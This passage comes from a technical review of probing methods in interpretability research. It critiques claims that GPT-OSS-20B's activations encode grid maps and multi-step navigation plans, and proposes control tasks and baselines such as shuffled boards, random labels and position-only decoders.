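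Linear maps can also vary in quality. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examined a transformer that Vafa and colleagues had trained in later work to predict the orbits of planets. Its designers divided each axis, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), into 7,000 bins and gave the model a token for each bin instead of numerical coordinates. Each token starts training with a random vector, so at first the model has no information about which bins are adjacent.

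Liu and colleagues looked for a direction in these vectors along which the bins line up in the right order. The best direction for each axis gave an *R*² of about 0.86. They still call the map poor, and its errors are large. If all the bins count equally, positions along the axis have a standard deviation of about 29 units. An *R*² of 0.86 then leaves a typical error of √0.14 × 29, or about 11 units, which is more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. When they plotted a circular orbit using the model's vectors, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds that preserved the general direction but not the detail.

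They then varied the training of much smaller transformers on simple waves and found that the unexplained share of the variation roughly followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D<sup>−1.15</sup> V<sup>1.33</sup>

where *D* is the amount of training data and *V* is the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins multiplies the unexplained share by about 2.5, while doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. Longer vectors barely helped beyond about eight entries. With many bins, each one appears too rarely in training for the model to learn where it belongs.

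Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the planet model might encode its map nonlinearly. They respond that better settings can produce a good linear map. That shows how to build a model with a linear map, but it doesn't rule out a nonlinear one in the original model. They also measured the token vectors before the first layer, which later layers could combine into a better map. Their result is stronger as an account of how the form of the input affects a linear map. Their formula can't be applied to GPT-OSS-20B because that model's training was too different, but their account suggests that its boards should be an easy case, since each coordinate has at most 15 values and small numbers are common in text.

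A linear probe may also fail because of where researchers take the activation. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Garg and Shani (2026) studied vision-language models, which process images as well as text. Much of their work concerns the text half of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They trained linear probes to identify the spatial relation in a caption, such as "on", then replaced it with another, such as "beneath", and checked whether the probes identified the new relation.

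The score is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of guessing. The information was linearly decodable at the tokens of the relation word, where the score was 0.930, just below the maximum of 0.938. It was nearly absent from the token that summarises the whole caption, where the score was 0.070, compared with 0.372 for a probe that received only a count of the words.

Decoding "beneath" at the word "beneath" mostly recovers the input, like decoding a wall at a wall's own token, so the high score is less impressive than it looks. Garg and Shani also ran a harder test, using a probe at the summary token to distinguish captions such as "cat on mat" from the same captions with the two objects swapped. The probe was right 57.4% of the time, whereas one that used only word counts would be right exactly 50% of the time. The summary token therefore encodes only weakly which object is where. They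 also cite Kang and colleagues (2026), who found that vision-language models use linear codes to bind objects to their locations, and that these codes affect the models' answers.

In GPT-OSS-20B, the MLP probe did far better than the linear probe, and the readout position can't explain the gap because both probes used the same tokens. Position would matter in a fairer test with per-cell linear probes. If those probes did badly at the end of the prompt, researchers would need to try them at other tokens, such as those where the model compares routes in its written reasoning, before concluding that the model has no linear map.

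## Checking that the probe reads the model and not the input

A probe can produce a good map even if the language model never built one. Boards of the same size have some cells in common, and the probe can label these without using the activation. A probe with millions of parameters can also memorise answers or work out the layout itself. The activation may also contain the prompt's symbols without the model having arranged them into rows and columns.

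| Source of a misleading score | Control |
|---|---|
| Regularities of the boards | A probe that receives the coordinates and the board size but no activations |
| Memorising or computing by the probe | Random labels; test layouts that never appear in training |
| Unorganised traces of the text | An untrained model or symbol counts in place of the activations; new rules for reading the same symbols |

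Arghal and colleagues report only one of these controls for their maps of GPT-OSS-20B's boards, a test on new data. They describe that data as held out in their README, but don't specify whether its layouts are new. All the steps of a run share the same walls and goal, so a probe that matched a board to one from training could fill in the rest from memory. Boards without interior walls have only one layout for each size, so only the positions of the agent and the goal can differ between training and test.

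### Walls that follow from position

The cells around the edge of a board are always walls. They make up 40 of the 121 cells on an 11×11 board (33%) and 24 of the 49 on a 7×7 board (49%). A probe given only coordinates and the board size could label all of them correctly.

It could also guess "open" for every cell inside the border. At density 0, this would be right for all but the agent and the goal, or 119 of 121 cells on an 11×11 board. The average over all densities depends on how many walls the boards have. Arghal and colleagues don't report this, but it can be estimated from their other figures. If a 7×7 board has *w* walls on average, it has 47 − *w* open cells. Multiplying each count by recall over precision gives the number of cells with each label, and these numbers must add up to 49:

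w(0.83/0.83) + (47 − w)(0.52/0.81) + 1.00/0.20 + 0.99/0.30 = 49

The solution is about 29 walls, only five of them inside the border. The same calculation for 11×11 boards gives about 60 walls, 20 of them inside. (At the other sizes, the ratios for walls and open cells are too similar for the equation to give a reliable answer.) The rule "wall at the edge, open everywhere else" then compares with the general MLP probe as follows:

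| | 7×7 | 11×11 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the rule | 85% | 82% |
| Accuracy of the probe | 72.4% | 75.7% in the paper's text, 74.7% in its chart |
| Wall recall of the rule | 82% | 66% |
| Wall recall of the probe | 83% | 68% |

So a rule that ignores the model is more accurate than the probe and finds about as many walls. Rounding in the published figures could change the estimate for 11×11 boards by about five walls in either direction, but the rule would still do better than the probe.

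The separate probe for 7×7 boards does better, with an accuracy of 89%. That is four percentage points above the rule, or two cells per board, which are the cells containing the agent and the goal. The score is therefore good evidence that the activations encode those two positions precisely, but not that they encode the interior walls.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because the probe was trained on balanced data, which lowered its overall accuracy but helped it identify the agent and the goal, and the rule never identifies either. A fairer baseline would be the same MLP, trained on the same balanced data, with the model's activation removed from its input. Researchers could then compare this baseline with the probe label by label.

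The probe would probably beat a baseline without activations at locating the agent. Such a baseline has to guess the same cell on every board of a given size. The real probe's top choice for the agent was correct 83% of the time on 7×7 boards and 40% on 15×15 boards, which have 169 interior cells. The agent moves during each run, so guessing a fixed cell is unlikely to be as accurate. The baseline would be more informative for the goal, which stays still and may appear in some cells more often than others.

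The estimated wall counts also make it almost certain that the reported accuracy excludes padding, which the paper doesn't specify. Padding far outnumbers the real cells on a 7×7 board, so including it could change the score substantially. With 29 walls and 18 open cells, the recall figures imply that the probe labelled about 72% of the real cells correctly, which matches the reported 72.4%. The same calculation agrees with the accuracy in the paper's chart to within half a percentage point at all five sizes. For scores that included padding to match this closely, the probe would have to label padding correctly almost exactly as often as real cells at every size that has padding.

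### Random labels and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, from the activations of an early language model called ELMo. In the control task, they give each word a random tag and keep it the same in every sentence. "Cat" might always be a verb. ELMo had no reason to encode these tags, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

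selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

On the real task, the large MLP was only 0.1 percentage points better than the linear probe, but it was far better at memorising random tags. Cutting it to 10 hidden units barely reduced its accuracy on the real task. Weight decay and smaller training sets could also raise selectivity, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, did not raise it consistently.

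The map probe for GPT-OSS-20B has 1,024 hidden units, about as many as Hewitt and Liang's least selective probes. It was trained with weight decay, but without a control task we can't tell whether the decay was strong enough. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units probably wouldn't work, because a probe needs much more capacity to reproduce a whole layout than to tag a word.

Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the baseline for probe accuracy, but it has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, so the task has little in common with real language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting a pretrained model scored 74.48% on random tags. This made it look the least selective of the probes, although the paper's other results suggested the opposite. The paper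 therefore questions whether success on a control task comes from the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative to selectivity that measures how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations, and reports that it needs less tuning of the probe.

Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives each word a random label, doesn't transfer directly to grids. Most words in their test sentences also occur in training, so memorising the labels helps the probe. If each cell of each board had its own random label, no probe could beat chance on new layouts. If each position instead had the same random label on every board, the probe could learn the label from the coordinates without using the activation.

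*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has a control that would work better. Its probes predict whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

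The equivalent control for a map probe pairs each activation with the layout of a different board of the same size. This preserves the border and every other regularity of position, but the activation no longer contains information about the labels. Any gap in accuracy between the real probe and this control on new layouts would come from the activations.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) used a control task that prevented a false conclusion about function vectors. These are directions that researchers compute from examples of a task and add to a model's activations to make it perform the task. Across 12 tasks and six models, Nadaf found ten cases in which the vector worked although the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to earlier layers, did not produce the right answer at any layer.

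Nadaf then trained MLP probes with 1,024 hidden units and tested them on inputs held out of training. Each had a matching control probe, trained on the same activations but with the answers shuffled among the inputs. When the task was to name an object's colour, the correct answer was among the real probes' top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time, compared with 88% to 99% for the control probes. The control probes scored so high because there are few common colours, so a fixed list of ten usually includes the right one, much as a probe that always answers "wall" is always right at the edge of a board.

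In other cases the probes found real information. When the task was to give a word's first letter, the probe on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B scored 91.2%, its control 34.6% and the logit lens 8.1%. The probes recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. Nadaf's description of the other five as invisible to every decoder tried is too strong, because three of them are the colour task, where the control scored so high that the probe could beat it by little or nothing even if the information was there.

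### Scores without the model's processing

Another control runs the probe on a simpler representation instead of the model's activations. Hewitt and Liang ran their probes on an untrained network that received ELMo's basic word vectors. The linear probe scored 96.3% on part-of-speech tagging, almost the same as the 96.6% it scored on ELMo's trained second layer. Accuracy barely distinguished the two, but selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer, so the probe seems to have relied more on word identity in the untrained network.

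An untrained transformer would be a useful control for grids too. Even with random weights, attention carries some information from the board to the end of the prompt, and a strong probe might recover part of it.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, removed the network altogether. Static word vectors give each word a single vector, learned from the words that tend to appear near it. Barenholtz used them to repeat published decoding experiments, including Gurnee and Tegmark's maps of places and timelines of historical figures. These are the results on the items that had every kind of vector:

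| Input to the probe | *R*² for latitude / longitude | Median error | *R*² for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (GloVe), averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| One static vector per Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

The article vectors match Pythia on coordinates and come close to Llama-2 on dates, although they involve no processing of context. They have the advantage that each vector identifies its place or person unambiguously, whereas a language model has to infer which one is meant from the name.

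Llama-2 still locates places much more precisely, but most of its high *R*² comes from putting them in the right country. Guessing the average location of each place's country would give an *R*² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predictions and the true latitudes was only 0.35 on a slightly larger set of places, compared with 0.06 for GloVe. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of training, every method predicted its coordinates worse than a constant guess. On historical periods left out of training, the language models kept a small advantage, with an *R*² of 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, while the static vectors scored below zero.

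Barenholtz found a similar pattern for inner states. Static vectors could distinguish sentences about pain from matched controls, though language models separated them better. The static vectors also identified which of twelve emotions a story described 41% to 51% of the time, although the stories never named the emotion. This baseline does not apply to experiments that change a model's behaviour by editing its activations.

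Word statistics can't explain a decoded grid in the same way. The word "Paris" tends to appear near other French words, but the wall symbol has the same static vector on every board. Averaging the vectors over a board therefore captures only how many symbols of each kind it has, so two layouts with the same counts have the same average.

These counts could still help a probe because they give the size and density of the board, and a probe could predict "wall" more often on dense boards. They would also make a stronger baseline for the distance probes than board size alone, because the shortest route tends to get longer with density as well as size.

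Researchers could also easily leave out a whole group of grids by training the general probe on four board sizes and testing it on the fifth. If the probe failed, it might have learned a separate lookup for each size instead of reading a map that works the same way at every size.

### Changing what the symbols mean

Random labels can't show whether a strong probe is computing its answers from just a list of the prompt's symbols, because the probe couldn't compute random labels from those symbols.

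Jin and Rinard (2023) devised a control for this problem in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. Each training text had five pairs of 8×8 grids, showing the world before and after the program ran but never the states in between, followed by the program. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new examples.

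As the model wrote each instruction, Jin and Rinard used probes to decode the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. A probe could score well because the model tracks the robot, or because the activations only encode the instructions so far and the probe has learned to execute them.

Jin and Rinard tested whether the activations held the robot's states or only a list of instructions from which the probe worked out the states. They kept the activations the same and changed what the instructions meant. In the "flip" version, they swapped the meanings of "turn left" and "turn right". In the "adversarial" version, they reassigned the meanings of all five instructions, so that, for example, "turn right" meant "move". They worked out where the robot would have gone under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict those states. If the activations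 held only a list of instructions, the new probes should do as well as the old ones.

| Probe | Original meanings | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer MLP | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer MLP | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

(The scores are geometric means of the accuracy on the three properties.)

The original meanings were easier to decode every time, so Jin and Rinard reject the idea that the activations contain only a list. But the two-layer MLP still scored 76.1% on meanings the model had never encountered. Its 82.3% on the original meanings therefore shows much less about the model than it seems to, and the 6.2-point gap between the two scores is better evidence.

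Even that gap may arise because the adversarial meanings make the probe's task harder. Picking up or putting down a marker normally doesn't turn or move the robot, but under the adversarial meanings all five instructions do one or the other, so the probe has more changes to track. The flip version avoids this problem because it mostly mirrors the robot's path. But a probe can easily convert the true path into its mirror image, so we would expect only a small drop even from a model that tracks the robot perfectly.

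In the second half of training, the gap between scores on the original and flipped meanings grew for all three probes as the model got better at writing correct programs. A fixed difference in difficulty wouldn't produce a growing gap. The probes also scored well early in training, but they did equally well with the flipped meanings. At that stage the model often wrote the same program whatever the example, at one point nine "pick up marker" instructions in a row, so there was almost nothing to predict.

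The same idea could test whether GPT-OSS-20B computes distance. On an open board, if the goal is Δ*r* rows below the agent and Δ*c* columns to its right, the true distance is

d = |Δr| + |Δc|

Now imagine a rule under which each move down also shifts the agent one column to the right, and each move up shifts it one column to the left. Ignoring the edges of the board, the distance becomes

d′ = |Δr| + |Δc − Δr|

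An MLP probe needs four hidden units to compute either distance from the two positions. If the activations contained only the positions, probes should predict *d* and *d*′ about equally well on boards of a single size. If the model had already computed the true distance, probes should predict *d* better than *d*′.

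## Decoding multi-step plans

A decoded map doesn't show which route the agent will take. On the example board from the first section, the agent at (1,1) has to go down, right, right and up. Arghal and colleagues trained a probe, which they call a plan decoder, to predict up to ten such moves from activations recorded before GPT-OSS-20B had reasoned about the first one. The labels are the moves the model went on to make, including its mistakes.

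GPT-OSS-20B reasons from scratch before every move, with no record of earlier moves in its prompt. Activations from before the first move can therefore affect the fourth move only through the first move's effect on the board. If the decoder correctly predicts the fourth move from those activations, the model may have worked out a route at the start and then worked out the same route again later. Alternatively, the early activations may just contain facts about the board that let the decoder predict the model's moves.

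### From three activations to ten moves

The decoder works as follows:

1. Take the activations at the last three tokens before reasoning, all from the same layer. These are three vectors, h₁, h₂ and h₃, with 2,880 entries each.
2. Multiply each vector by the same matrix, which shortens it to 1,024 entries, and normalise the result.
3. Start from ten further vectors, called queries, one for each coming move. Training sets their values, and they are the same for every board.
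4. Let each query collect information from the three shortened vectors through cross-attention, which is attention from one set of vectors to another.
5. Convert what each query has collected into a probability for up, down, left and right, and keep the most probable move.

In step 4, the query for move *t* gives each of the three vectors a weight and adds up the results. With h̃<sub>i</sub> for a shortened vector, and leaving out a scaling constant, one attention head computes

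α<sub>t,i</sub> = softmax<sub>i</sub>(q<sub>t</sub> · Kh̃<sub>i</sub>)

z<sub>t</sub> = α<sub>t,1</sub>Vh̃₁ + α<sub>t,2</sub>Vh̃₂ + α<sub>t,3</sub>Vh̃₃

*K* and *V* are learned matrices. Each move has its own query, so the decoder can extract different information from the same activations for move 1 than for move 7. Each layer has eight heads, and Arghal and colleagues tried decoders with one, two and four layers.

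They trained the decoder on 3,000 runs over all five board sizes, with another 600 for validation and 300 for the final test.

### Why the decoder predicts every move at once

Arghal and colleagues used a decoder that predicts all ten moves at once. Most models that generate sequences are instead autoregressive, meaning they feed each prediction into the next, so they could add moves that the activations don't encode. If the activations encoded only that the first move is "right", an autoregressive decoder could continue with "right, right" because agents often keep going straight, and some of its sequences would be correct by luck. When all the moves are predicted at once, the fourth prediction can't depend on the first three. Arghal and colleagues conclude that any coherent sequence must rest on information already in the activations.

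That is true, but the information doesn't have to be a plan. Suppose that the goal on an open board is three columns to the right of the agent and two rows below it, and that the agent usually makes its horizontal moves first. The query for move *t* can then apply this rule:

- right if *t* is 1, 2 or 3
- down if *t* is 4 or 5

Each query only has to compare its own number with the horizontal distance, so the queries could produce a perfect five-move plan from activations that contained only the positions of the agent and the goal. This shortcut wouldn't work in a maze, where the right direction for move 4 depends on the walls around the cell the agent has reached by then. Separate scores for each wall density would therefore be useful, because a decoder that did well only on open boards would probably be using positions.

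Predicting all the moves at once can also make a decoder miss a plan. If the goal is one square right and one square down from the agent on an open board, "right, down" and "down, right" are equally short. When the activations don't determine which one the model will choose, each query assigns equal probability to right and down, and the decoder may output "right, right". An autoregressive decoder would predict down after right because it conditions each move on the earlier ones.

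The predictions may not be fully independent either. In each layer of a standard transformer decoder, the queries exchange information through self-attention before they attend to the input. Arghal and colleagues mention only cross-attention and don't say whether their decoder also has self-attention. If it does, the queries have no information about the board to exchange in the first layer. From the second layer on, the query for move 4 could use what the query for move 3 had collected, and the decoder could coordinate its own predictions. Only the one-layer decoder is certain to be free of this problem. Inspecting the trained decoders that Arghal and colleagues released would show whether the deeper ones have self-attention.

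### Accuracy before reasoning

Prefix accuracy at *N* is the share of runs in which the first *N* predicted moves all match the moves the model made, so one wrong prediction makes every longer prefix wrong. The two-layer decoder predicted the first move correctly in 41.5% of runs, the first five moves in 7.3%, the first six in 5.0% and the first seven in 3.8%.

The first move is the hardest to decode. When the first five predictions were right, the sixth was also right in about 68% of cases, and when the first six were right, the seventh was right in 76%. This must be partly because the runs that are still correct at *N* = 5 are the easy ones. Consecutive moves also tend to be the same, so a decoder that gets the direction right once is likely to stay right for a while.

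A first-move accuracy of 41.5% is low for a model that makes the optimal move 78.7% of the time even on the largest boards. It suggests that the model usually hasn't chosen a move when it starts to reason, or at least hasn't encoded one at these three tokens.

### Guessing without a plan

Arghal and colleagues compare the decoder with random guessing among the four moves, which succeeds with probability 0.25<sup>N</sup>. At *N* = 5 that is about 0.1%, so the decoder looks about 75 times better than chance. Arghal and colleagues cite this baseline on their poster as the evidence for multi-step information in the activations. But it is very easy to beat, as some other ways of guessing show:

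| Method | *N* = 1 | *N* = 5 | *N* = 6 | *N* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer decoder | 41.5% | 7.3% | 5.0% | 3.8% |
| Random move each time | 25% | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.006% |
| Random choice between the two directions towards the goal | 50% | 3.1% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| The same direction for every move on every board | 25% | 4.5% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| The decoder's first move, repeated | 41.5% | 7.4% | 4.8% | 3.1% |

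The last two rows assume that the agent starts in each direction equally often and repeats its previous move 65% of the time. The 65% was picked to bring the last row close to the decoder's score at *N* = 5, but it isn't extreme. An agent that goes right three times and then down twice repeats its previous move on three of the four moves after the first. The real rate is easy to count in the runs that Arghal and colleagues released.

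Under that assumption, a decoder that ignored the activations and always answered "right, right, right, right, right" would be correct 45 times as often as random guessing. Beating 0.25<sup>N</sup> is therefore not evidence that the activations encode a plan, and on longer prefixes it isn't even evidence that the decoder uses the activations. The result for the first move is more solid, because a decoder without activations couldn't get 41.5% unless the model starts in one direction much more often than the others.

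The comparison with the two directions is harder to interpret. If the goal is below and to the right, every shortest route on an open board consists of moves down and right, and a random choice between them matches a given five-move sequence with probability 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. The decoder does more than twice as well at *N* = 5, but worse at *N* = 1. This would be odd if the decoder had learned the two directions and something more. A likelier reading is that it often gets the direction wrong, but gains on longer prefixes because real moves come in straight runs, which the formula 0.5<sup>N</sup> ignores. (The formula also ignores walls, which can force the agent to move away from the goal. On dense boards, guessing between the two directions would do worse than the table suggests.)

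The last row weakens the evidence for multi-step plans the most. A decoder that recovered only the first move and repeated it would score about as well as the real one on every prefix in the table. The published accuracies are therefore consistent with either a multi-step plan or a single decoded move combined with paths that tend to go straight.

Arghal and colleagues could separate the two with their existing data by scoring only runs in which a wall forces the agent to turn within the first few moves. On the example board, repeating the correct first move, "down", gives the wrong second move. A decoder that often predicted "down, right, right, up" on boards like this would have to be using the walls. The shuffled-board control from the previous section would also work here, because it keeps the straight stretches but removes any link between activation and route.

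Correctly predicting the model's mistakes would be even better evidence. A decoder that computes the route itself from a map in the activations will predict good moves. If the decoder also predicted when the model would take a wrong turn, and which one, on boards where the model's map was accurate, it would probably be decoding something about the model's choice.

However, exact matching is a harsh standard. When the goal is three columns and two rows away, an open board has ten shortest routes. If the model chose evenly among them, a decoder with perfect knowledge of the board would match its five moves only 10% of the time. Arghal and colleagues could use the repeated runs from their behavioural tests to measure how often two runs on the same board start with the same five moves. A decoder score of 7.3% would be impressive if runs matched 15% of the time, but poor if they matched 60% of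 the time.

### How long the plans are

The decoder can predict up to ten moves, but the true plans averaged 4.93. Before the model began reasoning, the decoder predicted an average of 4.81 moves. It predicted the exact length in 15.7% of runs, and its median error was one move. Arghal and colleagues take this as further evidence of a coarse plan.

Knowing the path length doesn't require a plan, however, because on an open board it is just the Manhattan distance between the agent and the goal. A good average is even weaker evidence of a plan, because a decoder that always answered "five moves" would be off by only 0.07 on average. Arghal and colleagues don't report the median error of such a constant guess.

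The short plans also make the accuracy at larger *N* ambiguous. Suppose a run has three moves and the decoder predicts all of them. Its score at *N* = 5 depends on a rule that Arghal and colleagues don't give:

| Treatment of a three-move plan at *N* = 5 | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Count it as a failure | The score can't exceed the share of runs with at least five moves |
| Leave it out | The score covers only the longer runs, which are fewer and mostly harder |
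| Require the decoder to predict "finished" for moves 4 and 5 | Part of the score comes from knowing when the run ends, so 0.25<sup>N</sup> no longer applies |
| Check only the three moves that exist | A short plan that is right once stays right up to *N* = 10 |

Arghal and colleagues report that accuracy approaches zero beyond about *N* = 8. The last rule is therefore unlikely, because every short plan that the decoder got right would keep accuracy up at larger *N*. The choice between the first two rules matters a good deal. If half the runs had fewer than five moves, the same predictions would score 7.3% under the first rule and 14.6% under the second.

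The size of the test set is also uncertain. The four-layer decoder's 40.31% accuracy on the first move and the 15.71% for exact length correspond to 77 and 30 runs out of 191, but neither corresponds to a whole number of runs out of 300. The test may have left out runs of more than ten moves, which would explain both these figures and the short plans. If the agent and the goal started in random cells, the average distance between them on boards without walls would be six moves across the five sizes, and walls would increase it.

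The decoder got five moves right in about 14 of the 191 runs and seven moves right in about 7 runs. Adding or removing two or three lucky runs would visibly change the end of the curve.

### Does a larger decoder do better?

Arghal and colleagues offer an argument that the decoder isn't doing the navigating itself. If it were, a larger decoder should do better, since it could carry out more of the search. In fact accuracy on the first move fell as they added layers:

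| Layers | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move correct | 45.5% | 41.5% | 40.3% |

At *N* = 5 the four-layer decoder scored 6%, also slightly below the two-layer decoder's 7.3%.

We would expect this pattern if the decoders extracted simple information that was already there, but also if they overfitted. In a standard layer of width 1,024, cross-attention alone has four matrices with a total of 4.2 million weights. With the matrix that shortens the activations, the one-layer decoder has at least 7 million weights and the four-layer one nearly 20 million. The training set contained 3,000 runs, or roughly 15,000 moves if the plans were as long as those in the test. All three decoders could memorise that many answers, the largest most easily, so it might be better at computing routes and still do worse on new boards. The validation runs allow researchers to stop training before the decoders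 memorise too much, but stopping early doesn't make 3,000 boards enough to learn navigation from.

The differences are also small. The gap between one layer and four is 5.2 percentage points, or ten runs out of 191, and retraining the same decoder from a different random start could change its score by several runs.

Even without these problems, the argument would apply only to searching a maze for a route. A decoder would need many layers to do that, because it would have to follow the corridors step by step. On the open board, the rule needs only one comparison per query, which a one-layer decoder can learn. The decoder's success there therefore doesn't rule out that it computes the moves from positions itself.

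A more direct test would be to train the same decoder on known information instead of the activations, first on only the true positions of the agent and the goal, and then on the entire true board. If the decoder reached 7.3% at *N* = 5 from the positions alone, the original result would not show that the activations contain anything more. Training on ten times as many runs would test the overfitting explanation, because the larger decoders should then do at least as well as the smaller ones if overfitting is the problem.

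### Evidence of plans in other models

Several researchers have looked for plans in language models using Blocksworld, a standard planning problem in which a robot arm rearranges blocks on a table into a given stack. The arm can hold one block at a time and lift only a block with nothing on top of it. *Unlocking the Future* (2024), by Men, Cao and colleagues, reports that when a language model plans successfully, its activations encode a few of the coming decisions to some extent. These decisions are easiest to decode from the early layers. Accuracy falls for decisions further ahead, as it does with GPT-OSS-20B.

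The restriction to successful planning makes the result harder to interpret. When the model succeeds, its upcoming decisions are also correct, so a probe that solves part of the problem gets the same score as a probe that decodes the model's intentions. The task was also easier than writing a plan. According to *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, 2026), the models in this work, fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, only had to fill in blanks from a set of options.

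Emami and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on example plans to write complete plans for Blocksworld and for Logistics, a problem about delivering packages by plane. The fine-tuned models solved nearly all new problems of the same size. To probe them, Emami and colleagues stopped a plan at a random point, added each possible next action in turn, valid or not, and averaged the activations over that action's tokens. Linear probes then predicted whether the action was valid and whether particular facts about the blocks or packages would be true after it.

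The probes for validity were almost perfect from the middle layers on, with an F1 score of about 1.0 (F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high). The probes for facts had mixed results. In Blocksworld, they were perfect for whether the arm was empty but poor for which block was on which, and the arrangement of the blocks is the closest thing Blocksworld has to a map.

The perfect score for the arm means little. Picking up or unstacking a block always leaves the arm full, while stacking a block or putting it down always leaves it empty. A probe that uses activations from the action's tokens could predict the arm's state from the action's name, without any information about earlier steps.

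The poor score for the arrangement may understate how much the model encodes about it. Unstacking block A from block B is valid only if A is on B, so the activations must have contained such facts for the validity probes to be near-perfect. The model may represent a block's position mainly at the tokens of actions that mention that block. In that case, a probe for "A is on B" would do badly at the tokens of an action that involves two other blocks.

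Emami and colleagues also compared three kinds of training plan. "Actions ranked correctly" is the share of test plans in which the model gave every valid next action a higher probability than every invalid one.

| Training plans | Actions ranked correctly, Blocksworld | Actions ranked correctly, Logistics | Goals reached with six blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80% | 82% | 0% |
| Random walks that never return to an earlier state | 36% | 33% | 53% |
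| Optimal plans | 9% | 4% | 59% |

(Training problems had three to five blocks, so six was new to all the models.) Linear probes could identify valid actions from the activations of all three models, so the low scores for optimal plans don't show that those models lacked this information. A model trained on optimal plans learns to give a low probability to actions that are legal but useless. In the last column, which is more relevant to plans, the models that were best at ranking legal actions reached no goals on the larger problems. Information about which single actions are possible is different from a route to the goal, and Emami and colleagues' probes tested only for the former. They also didn't test whether the models use the information that the probes decoded.

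Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, found a similar divide in behaviour. They gave models from three families eight types of planning question and fitted statistical models of the abilities behind the scores. The best fit had two abilities, neither of which could make up for the other. One covers local questions, such as which actions are possible now and what state they lead to, and the other covers questions about the whole problem, such as whether the agent can ever reach a given state. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first much more than the second. In a separate test, they asked models to judge candidate answers and trained linear probes on the activations to do the same. The probes were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the models themselves. The activations apparently contained information that the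 models did not use in their judgements, but this information was about the answers they were given, not about plans of their own.

Other researchers have looked for signs that a model has settled on later output before writing what comes in between. Arghal and colleagues cite *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) as an example. Decoding a general property of a response in advance, such as its length, is comparable to predicting how many moves a run will take, which is easier than predicting the moves themselves.

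The best evidence of a plan comes from outside language models. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent trained by trial and error to play Sokoban, a grid puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They decoded plans from the agent's activations and found that intervening on those plans changed its behaviour. The main objection to the plan decoder for GPT-OSS-20B is that the probe may have worked out the plans itself. For the Sokoban agent, the intervention answers this objection, because there would have been no plan in the activations to edit if only the probe had been planning.

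GPT-OSS-20B may not have similar plans. The Sokoban agent can't write anything down, so it can only plan several moves ahead in its activations. GPT-OSS-20B is about to write out its reasoning, so it has little need to find a route before it starts writing.

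## Comparing activations before and after reasoning

Arghal and colleagues also took activations just after GPT-OSS-20B had finished its written reasoning about a move. The board was harder to decode from these activations than from those taken before reasoning, but the next move was easier to decode. They conclude that reasoning reorganises the model's representations away from the board's layout and towards the choice of a move. However, each set of activations comes from only three tokens, so information that seems harder to decode after reasoning may still be available at other tokens.

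### The same tokens at two points

The comparison is possible because the three chat template tokens at the end of the prompt appear again after the reasoning, where they close it and open the answer. Because the tokens are identical, any difference between their activations must come from their position and the text before them. Activations at the first set can depend only on the prompt, while those at the second can also depend on the reasoning, which may already state the decision, for example "so go down".

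After either set of activations, the model still has to write an opening bracket and the word "action" before its move, because the prompt asks for the answer as a JSON object.

### A weaker map and a clearer next move

After reasoning, the accuracy of the decoded map falls from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues don't specify the board size, but 75% is the probe's score on 11×11 boards, where the drop would mean about 18 more wrong cells out of 121. Recall drops notably for the agent, the goal and open cells, and precision drops for the agent and the goal.

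If the probe missed both the agent and the goal on every board, its accuracy would fall by less than two percentage points, so most of the new errors must be on other cells. Some are probably open cells that the probe labels as agent or goal, as it did before reasoning.

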